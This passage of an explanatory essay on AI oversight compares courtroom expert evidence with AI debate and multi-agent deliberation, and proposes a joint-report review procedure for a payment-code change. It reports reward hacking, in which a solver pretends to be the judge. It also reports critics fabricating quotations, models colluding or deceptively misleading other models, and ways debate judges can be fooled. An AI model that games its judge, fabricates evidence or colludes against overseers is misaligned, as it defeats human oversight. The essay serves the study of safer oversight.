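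The same explanation partly fits the other experiments. Khan's debaters had read a text that the judge had not, and Carro and colleagues' human judges lacked facts that the model judges already had. But nobody recorded whether Carro's human judges checked the arguments or just found one side more plausible. So several studies provide evidence that debate works better when the judge knows less than the debaters, but the evidence about checking comes mostly from one.

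### What a court's judge can check

The critic in the tree problem turned a question about a whole program into a small calculation, so a novice could check its statement. Goldman calls such statements exoteric. A good expert witness can sometimes do the same for a judge. In the RAND experiment's theft case, anyone can count the people on the stairwell, and in Colorado an opposing expert can rerun a groundwater model with a different number. A judge in court can also compare an expert's quotation with the original document, or ask an ordinary witness about a fact the expert assumed.

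More often, the disagreement comes down to something the judge cannot test, as when two experts read the X-ray in opposite ways. But the overseer of a programming model can run the program with n = 3 and see that it fails.

Kovera's mock jurors judged research better after a visual demonstration of its flaws, so people may also need something specific to check. The jurors were assessing psychological studies, so the similarity to Elasky's judges is only suggestive.

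Concurrent evidence relies heavily on the judge's questions, but such questions have made little difference in AI debates. Elasky and colleagues let one of their judges ask questions between rounds and found no significant effect on accuracy, and they report that Khan's experiments had a similar result. A model that doesn't understand a solution well enough to judge it may not know what to ask. The medical expert in the Civil Justice Council's survey made the same complaint about an English judge.

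Elasky and colleagues recommend that overseers test debate on each new kind of task before relying on it. Overseers can run it on a sample of problems with known answers, measure whether the critic outperforms the judge, and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

### When training rewards the critic

The experiments so far used models not trained to win debates. Training is a harder test, because a model rewarded for convincing the judge will learn any tactic that succeeds. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. One copy solved each problem and another criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the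 researchers also trained a solver without a critic.

The solver without a critic learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one, and did not fall back. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap:

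(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

It matters more that accuracy did not decline, because on tasks with no known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

Rebuttals helped here only when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. Elasky and colleagues had left open whether rebuttals might matter more in training, and it seems they do when the judge is weak enough.

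The critics picked at harmless ambiguities in the problems, and with the weakened judge they also made up quotations and claimed the solver had misread the question. The judge often accepted their claims. The researchers had told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to attack as strongly as possible, but after training both groups behaved the same way because the reward for winning outweighed the instructions.

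Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long answers, which the judge was biased towards. Limiting the critic to 150 words solved this but left it less room to explain a subtle mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit might cause the judge to miss real flaws.

### Arguments too long to check

An honest debater can also lose. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal mistake was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could not say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it is the most serious objection to using debate to oversee systems much more capable than the judge.

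Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it has smaller prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none picks a number X, then asserts that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate, because the judge could learn to distrust arguments that require someone to factor a huge number. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

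Long arguments can easily contain mistakes even when everyone is honest. If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 37%. If exactly one step is wrong, a judge who checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding it. And when the argument is correct, a dishonest critic can still claim that there must be a mistake somewhere, just as an honest critic would about a flawed argument.

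Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this problem by changing which side has to find the mistake. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each claim a probability. The prover must then pick one probability and argue that it is too high or too low. If the argument contains a flaw that neither model can locate, the estimator can give many of the claims a low probability, and the argument fails because the prover can't show which estimate is wrong. This is a little like the burden of proof in a lawsuit, where the party making a claim loses if the evidence doesn't settle it.

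An honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation, but some correct arguments will also lose. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if it can find an argument whose conclusion holds when the probability of each claim changes slightly. A program that passes many overlapping tests could meet this condition, but a single chain of 100 delicate steps might not. An earlier version of the proof defined the condition incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error. For an overseer, rejecting some good work is usually better than accepting work with a hidden flaw, but doing so could exclude a model's most original work.

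The proof also assumes that the human judges the smallest claims correctly. It therefore offers no protection against a short falsehood that persuades the judge, such as the critics' made-up quotations. A computer can easily catch those by checking whether a quotation appears in the original, but a misleading interpretation of a real quotation is much harder to catch.

Debate also depends on the two models remaining opponents. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that it gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that models that are already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge. Edmond's three neurosurgeons were in a similar position, on opposite sides of a case but with a shared interest in its outcome. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose starting debate training while the models are still well-behaved enough not to collude, but developers would need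 some way other than debate to know that they are.

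## AI models that confer: when agreement is evidence

Multi-agent deliberation is the closest AI counterpart to an expert conference because, unlike in debate, models may change their answers after reading each other's. Several models, often copies of the same one, first answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning, and answers again. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. Researchers usually call this "multi-agent debate", although the models are not assigned sides.

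Models that deliberate usually end up agreeing. An overseer who sees only the final answers can't tell whether one model found another's mistake, some followed the majority, or all of them would have made the same mistake without deliberating.

### Deliberation compared with a vote

A group of models can beat a single model without any discussion, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested what discussion adds by comparing a vote on the first answers from five copies of a model with a vote after the copies had discussed the questions. The questions came from seven tests, covering subjects that included arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

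| Model | One copy alone | Vote on first answers | Best of nine versions of deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting therefore accounts for the gains that researchers had credited to deliberation, and discussion slightly reduced accuracy on average. For Qwen, almost all of the decline was in arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time but the group was right only 76% of the time after two rounds of discussion. Without the arithmetic test, the two methods did equally well. Deliberation did a little better than voting on medical questions. These are small models, but a larger version of Qwen also did about as well with voting as with deliberation on the two tests that Choi and colleagues gave it.

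In their mathematical explanation, a model answers as if drawing a ball from an urn. Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so the model is right 60% of the time. After each round, the model adds one ball for every answer it has seen. Five identical copies will on average give three right answers and two wrong ones, leaving each urn with an average of nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. In any one discussion, the early answers may tip all the urns towards the same answer, so that the copies come to agree. But averaged over many discussions, the chance of a right answer stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

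The proof assumes that the models count answers and ignore reasons, so it can't show that reasons are useless. But in the experiments, the copies' average accuracy did stay roughly flat from round to round. Choi and colleagues also used the answer key to stop any copy from abandoning a correct answer. On formal logic questions, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%. Some of that gain must come from lucky guesses that the answer key locked in, but the gain suggests that the copies often reached a right answer and then abandoned it.

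Deliberation does much better on some tasks. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested groups of three different models on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and spies, who may do either. The models had to work out each character's role from what the characters said about each other. The group solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before discussion and 69% after it. With eight characters, its score rose from 3% to 36%. A stronger model broke any ties at the end, which may have inflated the group's score, but the individual models also improved by 22 to 42 percentage points.

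Wu and colleagues didn't test models that went through the puzzles again alone, so extra thinking may explain part of the gain. The type of task probably matters too, because a model can check a proposed solution to such a puzzle against what each character said rather than trust another model. Weak judges in AI debate also did best when they could check an objection themselves.

Even on these puzzles, models in the majority rarely changed their answers. Models that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, ending up right 34% of the time, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so less than 4% of the time.

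When models still disagree after deliberating, the minority is often worth listening to. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies discuss 1,754 questions for two rounds. The models still split two to one on 686 of them, and the dissenter was right in about a quarter of those splits. Those cases were hard to identify, and another model that read the discussions and picked a side did worse than always trusting the majority would have. A simple statistical program did better, using signs such as whether the dissenter had brought new evidence. It was right in 81% of the cases where it overruled the majority, though the researchers had tuned it to gain as much as possible on each test.

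### Conformity and persuasion

A model that changes its answer after a discussion might have changed it even without the discussion. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested this with five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. They analysed 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy answered these again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

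The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the answers they kept, 29% changed to another copy's answer once the copy saw what the others had chosen. Hao and colleagues call this conformity because the copy had seen no reasons. In another 487 cases, a copy changed its answer only after it could read the others' reasoning, which is the closest the experiment comes to persuasion.

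| Why the answer changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | One wrong answer to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Conformity | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Persuasion | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Persuasion did no better than conformity, and the copies gained most from thinking again. The comparison is slightly biased against persuasion, because it covers only the cases in which a copy had already seen the others' bare answers and kept its own. Conforming can also be sensible for a model that is often wrong, if the majority is usually right. But an overseer can count the first answers without any discussion, and so learns nothing new from conformity.

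Discussion also made the group's final answers no more accurate than reconsidering alone did. A vote on the first answers was right 76.2% of the time. Both reconsidering alone and full discussion raised this to 77.35%, but discussion took 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion turned 107 majority answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong. Nearly half of the copies that were wrong, and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone, had nobody to learn from because no other copy in their group had the right answer.

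False explanations can also persuade models. In another test, Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. It adopted a wrong answer 64% of the time when another model only stated it, and 87% of the time when the other model gave a plausible but false explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus were harder to mislead on the same questions, but false explanations still raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus.

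Telling models to think independently doesn't solve the problem. When Hao and colleagues gave this instruction to the copies most likely to conform, the copies adopted fewer wrong answers from each other but also fewer right ones, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

### Dominance among models

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether dominance effects like those among expert witnesses also occur among models. One model chose an answer after reading the opinions of five others, some of which had secret instructions to defend a wrong answer.

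A single misleading opinion usually did little harm when it was short, but a three-paragraph one lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by about 10 points on a set of questions that contained enough information to answer them. This doesn't prove that length alone is persuasive, because a longer argument can also contain more reasons. But the critics that Google trained also won by writing at length.

More capable models were also better at misleading the model that had to decide, but the number of wrong opinions had the largest effect. Accuracy collapsed for most models once three of the five opinions were wrong, and when all five were wrong, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

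If models speak in turn, the order also matters. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that the first speaker has a disproportionate influence on the group's answer. A strong model lost much of its influence when it spoke after weaker ones, and the group became less accurate. In a hot tub, an expert who always goes first can be at a disadvantage, but here the problem lies with the models that speak later, because they have read another model's answer before giving their own. The simple remedy, which Choi and colleagues used, is to have every model answer before it reads the others' answers.

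Professional titles seem to influence models less than they influence people. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave three small models messages and described the author as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record. All three models gave more weight to the track record than to the title, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than an author with no description. Favoring the track record is sensible, but the models took it from a single sentence they couldn't check, so someone who wanted to mislead them could easily have invented a good one.

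Batra and colleagues also investigated when models change their minds. They interrupted a model just after it had read the others' messages and made it answer before it could write any reasoning. In cases where the model went on to change its answer, Qwen3.5-9B already gave its new answer at this point 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it was reconsidering alone. The other two models showed the same pattern about as strongly or less so. Much of the reasoning that a model writes after a discussion may therefore justify a decision it has already made, which matters to an overseer who asks models to explain why they agree.

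### What a model still represents after giving way

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside language models for something like the false agreement in experts' joint reports. They used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out that the church is in Spain, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain.

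The experiment went like this:

1. The model answered alone. Ni and Zou kept only the questions that it got right.
2. Three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", without giving reasons.
3. The model answered again. Just as it was about to do so, the researchers examined its internal activations, the numbers that it computes on the way to each word.

They read the activations with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates them into a ranked list of words the model is close to producing. The score is how often the unstated premise (Spain) appeared in the top 100 words, minus how often an unrelated country or city did. A score of 1 means the premise always appeared and the unrelated word never did, and 0 means they appeared equally often. The table gives the scores for models that had given way.

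They then repeated the experiment with the model's own first answer hidden from it.

| Model | Gave way, first answer visible | Gave way, first answer hidden | Premise score, visible | Premise score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In terms of the example, the models often said "Rome" while still representing Spain. That doesn't mean they still believed the answer was Madrid, since a model may represent Spain simply because the question leads there, whatever answer it gives. Looking for the premise among the top 100 words is also a lenient test. When Ni and Zou counted only the top ten, the score fell to 0.12 for the smaller Qwen model and to zero for the others. But in the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the premise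 brought back the original answer in 41% and 19% of cases, against 8% and 9% for an unrelated premise. So at least those two models could still use the premise after giving way.

Overseers can't yet use readings of models' internal states to find the right answer. When Ni and Zou let copies of a model deliberate freely, a vote based on the copies' internal states was mostly no more accurate than a vote based on what the copies said.

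The smaller Qwen model abandoned its first answer on 8% of the questions when it could see that answer and on 89% when it couldn't. A seemingly trivial choice about what to show a model can thus decide whether it agrees with the others. The effect was smaller in two of the other models, and Llama abandoned its first answer more often when it could see it. Every first answer in this experiment was correct, so keeping it was always right, but a model that could see a wrong first answer would presumably tend to keep that too.

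### Mistakes that models share

Models can also have correlated errors without reading each other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

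Using models from different companies helps only a little. In one study, models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Shared errors also affect models that act as judges. A judge model in the study rated less accurate models too highly because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them.

Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this in a study of 38 models on ten tests. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong models would pick the same wrong answer to each question. On their scale, 0 means no more shared failure than expected and 1 means as much as possible.

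They also measured how similar two models' writing was by testing how much a compression program could shorten their texts using patterns common to both. The pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. An overseer might therefore reduce shared errors by choosing models that write differently, although this is only a correlation. The low scores offer limited reassurance because the correction largely discounts wrong answers that nearly all models are prone to give. An overseer has most reason to fear these errors, since no choice of models would expose them.

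The models' errors are more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Surprising events push up all such correlations by making everyone wrong in the same direction, but they affect human forecasters too. The human range comes from other research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

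Checking how confident the models are may not reveal shared mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions and were confident in them. The comparison covered only 46 questions, too few to rule out chance.

Models may also overlook the same things. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked models to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and compared their choices with passages that ordinary readers had highlighted. When each picked 14 sentences from a typical document of 70, two readers had about four in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, had almost nine. Much of the overlap in both cases came from favouring sentences in similar positions, but the models agreed more than the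 readers even after the researchers corrected for that. Pairs of models from 2026 also agreed more than pairs from 2024.

The gap exists partly because the models all had the same instructions, while the readers highlighted for their own reasons. The study also measures what models select as important, not whether they are right. But two models listing the issues for a judge may well leave out the same one, as both experts did with the neighbour's wells in the quarry example.

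Discussion then removes much of the independence that is left. Batra and colleagues expressed this as a number of effective voters. If the correlation between three models' errors is ρ, the three together are worth

3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, three models are worth 1.5. The researchers looked at questions on which three copies of a model had initially disagreed. After twelve rounds of discussion, the copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 if they had reconsidered alone for as many rounds.

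In a shorter run of three rounds, discussion improved on the first vote by at most about one percentage point. But compared with reconsidering alone, it made the copies unanimously wrong on an extra 3.1% to 7.4% of questions, depending on the model. An overseer would normally find unanimity the most reassuring result.

### A hundred yes-or-no points

Suppose two models assess the same 100 yes-or-no points for a judge and each is wrong on 20, matching the earlier case of two experts who are each right 80% of the time. If the models' errors are independent, both are right on 64 points and both are wrong on 4. They therefore agree on 68 points and are wrong on 5.9% of those.

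Now suppose that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If two models have the same error rate p, the share of points on which both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). Here that gives

0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

The models now agree on 84 points, and they are wrong on 12 of those (14.3%). The judge sees half as many disputes as before and might conclude that the models are doing well, but the agreed points contain three times as many errors.

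Conferring can have a similar effect even if the models' errors were initially independent. Suppose the models discuss their 32 disputes and settle 20, without reopening the points they already agreed on. If they settle half of the 20 correctly, they add 10 errors to the original 4, and if they settle 80% correctly, they add 4.

| | Agreed points | Wrong agreed points | Share wrong | Disputes left |
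|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no conferring | 68 | 4 | 5.9% | 32 |
| Error correlation of 0.5, no conferring | 84 | 12 | 14.3% | 16 |
| Independent errors, conferring right half the time | 88 | 14 | 15.9% | 12 |
| Independent errors, conferring right 80% of the time | 88 | 8 | 9.1% | 12 |

The pessimistic case is plausible. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, discussion corrected a wrong majority exactly as often as it made a correct one wrong. The optimistic case is more likely on tasks like the logic puzzles, where models can check each other's answers.

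A judge who examines only the disputed points never sees the agreed points that are wrong. Even a judge who decided every dispute correctly would leave 4 errors in place if the models had not conferred, and 8 or 14 if they had. A judge who is right 70% of the time, however, would make 6 errors on the 20 points that the models settled. Models that are right 80% of the time would make 4, so conferring would help, but models that are right only half the time would make 10. Apart from saving time, conferring therefore helps only when the models settle their disputes more accurately than the judge would, which nobody can determine from the disputes that remain.

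Keeping the models' first answers helps a great deal. In the pessimistic case, half of the 20 points that the models settled by conferring are wrong, compared with about one in 17 of the points on which they agreed from the start. A judge who has the first answers can identify those 20 points and concentrate on them. First answers don't help find the 12 shared errors in the correlated case, because both models were wrong from the start. To find those, the judge has to test some of the agreed points against evidence that doesn't come from either model.

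## A joint-report procedure for AI oversight, step by step

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for AI oversight modelled on concurrent evidence or the expert conference, though several designs borrow from other parts of a trial. An online post, *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, suggests using the American rules of evidence to structure AI debate. Those rules keep some relevant evidence from jurors because it is more likely to mislead than help them. A mediator could similarly remove certain kinds of argument before the judge of a debate sees them. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes an evaluation method in which models act as a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) simulates a juvenile court hearing in seven fixed turns and records how the judge model's private opinion changes. Both courtroom simulations include lawyers and a judge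 but no expert witnesses. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues more generally that legal duties to give reasons could be a blueprint for overseeing systems that people do not understand.

Some existing tools come closer to a joint report, though their descriptions don't mention courts. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, describes a feature called Council. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report, and a third model summarises where the two agree and diverge. This resembles a joint report written without the experts meeting. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes "review tribunals" in which three AI reviewers separately assess the same code. In *Finding Common Ground* (2025), models simulate the participants in a decision conference, a structured meeting about a choice. Another model detects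 when they agree but does not check whether the agreed points are accurate.

The procedure below is therefore new. It is based on the court rules, with changes where the AI experiments support a different approach. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Court rule it copies | Failure it guards against | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed individual reports | England's separate reports before the experts meet | Conformity | Fairly strong, from several experiments with models |
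| 2. Anonymous written exchange, fully recorded | The expert conference without lawyers, except that courts keep it confidential | Dominance effects and secret interference | Weak, because nobody has compared it with a named exchange |
| 3. Joint report with reasons and changes of position | New South Wales' joint report, plus the Academy of Experts' advice on reasons and changes | False agreement | Court cases, but no experiment showing better decisions |
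| 4. Random checks of agreed points | None, though in England agreed points do not bind the parties | Correlated errors | A mathematical proof, if the list of points is complete |
| 5. Joint questioning on disputed points | England's practice direction, plus the Civil Justice Council's safeguards | Misunderstandings and unequal chances to reply | Mixed in court, and weak for models |
| 6. Separate questioning of each model | Ordinary cross-examination | Expert capture and collusion | Almost none |

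### The payment program

Suppose an online shop's payment program sends each charge to a card processor, the company that passes it on to the customer's bank. Sometimes the program gets no reply, so it can't determine whether the charge went through. A coding model has written a change that makes the program retry the charge automatically. To avoid charging anyone twice, the program attaches a unique key to each charge, and the processor ignores a second request with the same key.

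The change affects 2,000 lines in 40 files. A reviewer at the shop has to decide whether it is safe to release. She understands payments and can run tests, but she can't read all the code. Two models, A and B, from different developers will assess the change for her. Neither model wrote it, because models that judge text tend to favour their own output. Elasky and colleagues list this bias among the known weaknesses of model judges.

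### Sealed reports, and who sets the agenda

Each model first assesses the change alone five times, starting afresh each time. The shop stores all ten reports before either model sees the other's work. This step has the best evidence because, in Choi and colleagues' tests, a vote on models' first answers did at least as well on average as discussion. The stored reports also show whether either model later changed its position.

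Somebody has to decide which questions the models should concentrate on. The obvious shortcut is to ask the models in advance what the decision will depend on. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works. It defines a crux as a sub-question that a model answers differently across separate attempts at the same problem, and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

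Their models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. For each one, a model listed the likely cruxes in advance. The researchers then compared pairs of finished forecasts to find the factual questions on which they differed. Before one game, a model listed free throws as a possible crux, but its forecasts differed on whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

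To measure how well the two lists matched, the researchers pooled the cruxes, grouped those with nearly the same meaning, and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both lists. They then randomly shuffled the cruxes between the lists and counted again.

| | Groups with cruxes from both lists | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

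The models did "worse than a random shuffle", as Reber and colleagues put it, which shows that their advance lists differed systematically from the real cruxes. It doesn't show that random questions would have been better, because shuffling mixes real cruxes into both lists and so makes the lists similar. Asking for more specific questions narrowed the gap by about a third. Reading a single finished forecast also helped, but it still missed many cruxes for the basketball games.

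The study used mostly small models. It also counted every crux equally, so the models may have missed mainly unimportant ones. For the Metaculus events, the model that wrote the advance list had not seen the search results that the forecasts used. The study leaves open whether its method works for code changes, but it gives a good example of why the method would be useful there. A coding agent might skip every input that crashes its program without saying it has assumed those inputs do not matter.

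The shop should therefore build the agenda from the finished reports instead of an advance list. Ten reports make 45 pairs to compare, and a disagreement between two of A's own reports counts as much as one between A and B. But comparing reports finds only questions on which at least two of them differ, so a risk that all ten overlook never reaches the agenda. The reviewer should therefore also write her own short list before reading the reports, using the shop's past payment failures.

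### The exchange and the joint report

The models now read each other's arguments without knowing who wrote them, which is possible because the ten reports are unlabelled. VentureBeat reports that models in the LLM Council, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, already review each other's answers with the names removed. In the payment review, each distinct argument should appear only once, with no count of how many reports made it, since models may adopt an answer just because others gave it.

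The shop records the whole exchange, whereas courts keep experts' discussions "privileged and confidential", in the words of Alvarez & Marsal's *Growth in the Use of Conclaves and Concurrent Evidence*. Secrecy has little benefit here because Models A and B have no client to anger by conceding a point. A full record would also have exposed the solicitors' comments in the Kronospan case immediately.

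Meanwhile, fresh copies of both models should reconsider their reports without seeing the exchange. If the copies change their answers as often and as accurately as the models that took part in it, the exchange has added nothing.

A simple program then assembles the joint report from forms that the models fill in. On each point, a model gives its answer, its reason, the file or test that supports it, and whether it has changed its answer and why. No model writes the summary, because whoever drafts a joint report can control it. The forms also show when the models give the same answer for incompatible reasons. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) proposes detecting this automatically by comparing the models' decisions and measuring how similar their written reasoning is.

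Part of the joint report might look like this:

1. **Agreed from the start:** The change does not affect refunds. Both models say that the refund code is in a separate folder.
2. **Agreed after the exchange:** The program's log does not contain full card numbers. B had warned that failed retries would write them there. It changed its mind after A argued that the logging software hides them, but B did not check the software's settings.
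3. **Disputed:** Does a retried charge always carry its original key? A says yes, because the program creates the key before the first attempt. B says no, because the program keeps the key only in memory and loses it if it restarts.

The reviewer should check the second point before the first, because B changed its position on it without new evidence. Batra and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model's explanation for changing its mind may come after the decision, so she tests the claim herself instead of relying on B's explanation. She makes a payment with a test card, forces the retry to fail, and finds the full card number in the log, which shows that B's original position was correct.

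### Random checks of agreed points

The first point is more dangerous, because nothing in the reports suggests a problem. Models can be very poor at noticing mistakes. In a study described on AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. They recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but less than 25% of the incorrect. If 10% of the feedback were wrong, about 8% of the feedback approved by a model with those rates would still be wrong. Judging feedback on students' programs is a different task from assessing a payment system, but the figures show why a model's approval may mean little.

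A reviewer can guard against this by checking a random sample of the agreed points. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc work out how much such checks can prove. They borrow from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier asks for details before accepting or rejecting it.

Their example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. The organiser first writes a complete list of J requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap. She then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If there is a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so each check has at least a 1/J chance of finding it, however persuasive the model is. If she carries out a check correctly with probability c, the chance that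 a faulty schedule passes n checks is at most

(1 − c/J)ⁿ

With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, she needs 332 passed checks to get this below 5%. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking every requirement once would take less work. Random checks are more useful when there are many mistakes. If ten of the 100 requirements fail, 32 checks are enough.

More checks also give the organiser more chances to reject a good schedule by mistake. If she slips on one check in ten, she has only about a 3% chance of doing all 32 correctly. She should repeat any failed check before rejecting the schedule, or let a computer do the comparison. Smaller checks can also be more reliable than one large one. In another of the paper's examples, five quick tests of a matrix multiplication let a mistake through at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for redoing the whole multiplication once. But Zhang and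 colleagues assumed how often people would slip, and nobody has measured it for such reviews.

The payment program has some lists of this kind. Suppose a text search finds 60 places where the program sends a request to the processor, and each request needs a key. If six requests lack a key, checking 20 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one of the six. If only one lacks a key, the chance is 33%. The reviewer should have a computer check all 60 if it can, and save random checks for points that a person has to check.

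No finite list of checks can cover the most important claim, that the program will never charge anyone twice. Zhang and colleagues say their guarantees do not extend to how a program behaves on every input. Checking the points the models agree on also can't reveal what both left out. The list therefore has to come from the code or the reviewer, and she should settle it before the models start to argue so that they can't influence what she checks.

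One of the random checks in the payment review covers refunds. The reviewer requests a refund in the processor's test system and delays the reply. The customer receives the money twice, because the change altered a function that the refund code uses from another folder. Both models had looked only in the refund folder.

### Questioning the models together and separately

The reviewer next asks both models the same question about the disputed key, and neither sees the other's answer before giving its own. Elasky and colleagues ran their debates this way. It removes the advantage or disadvantage of speaking first, which a court can only spread between the experts by alternating who goes first. Each model then comments on the other's answer, and the reviewer alternates which one replies first to her follow-up questions. Finally, she summarises the dispute and asks both models to correct her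 summary, as English judges can with expert witnesses.

She should keep this short. In AI debates, the critic's first objection provided almost all the benefit, and judges' questions made little difference. Zhang and colleagues' simulations also show that a model can question another without catching its mistakes. In these simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On one set of science questions, 93.5% of the answers that Haiku accepted without revision were correct, compared with 51.1% of the rest. But on harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones. Haiku didn't have to carry out a specific check before accepting an answer. A judge may also respond to how a model argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) investigates this weakness of AI debate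 with detective stories.

The most useful question is therefore which test would prove each model wrong. B proposes stopping the program just after it sends a charge, restarting it, and counting the charges that reach the processor. A agrees that two charges would prove it wrong. The reviewer runs the test and finds two, so she doesn't have to decide which model understands the code better. If the models couldn't agree on a test, she would have to ask an engineer to read that part of the code or refuse to release the change.

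Last, the reviewer questions the models separately. She starts new copies of A and B that have not seen the exchange and asks each what the change's safety depends on outside the code. One answers that the processor must store each key for as long as the program keeps retrying. She checks the storage period in the processor's documentation. The processor deletes keys after 24 hours, but the program retries for three days. Neither model had mentioned this dependency in its reports, because the original question was about the code.

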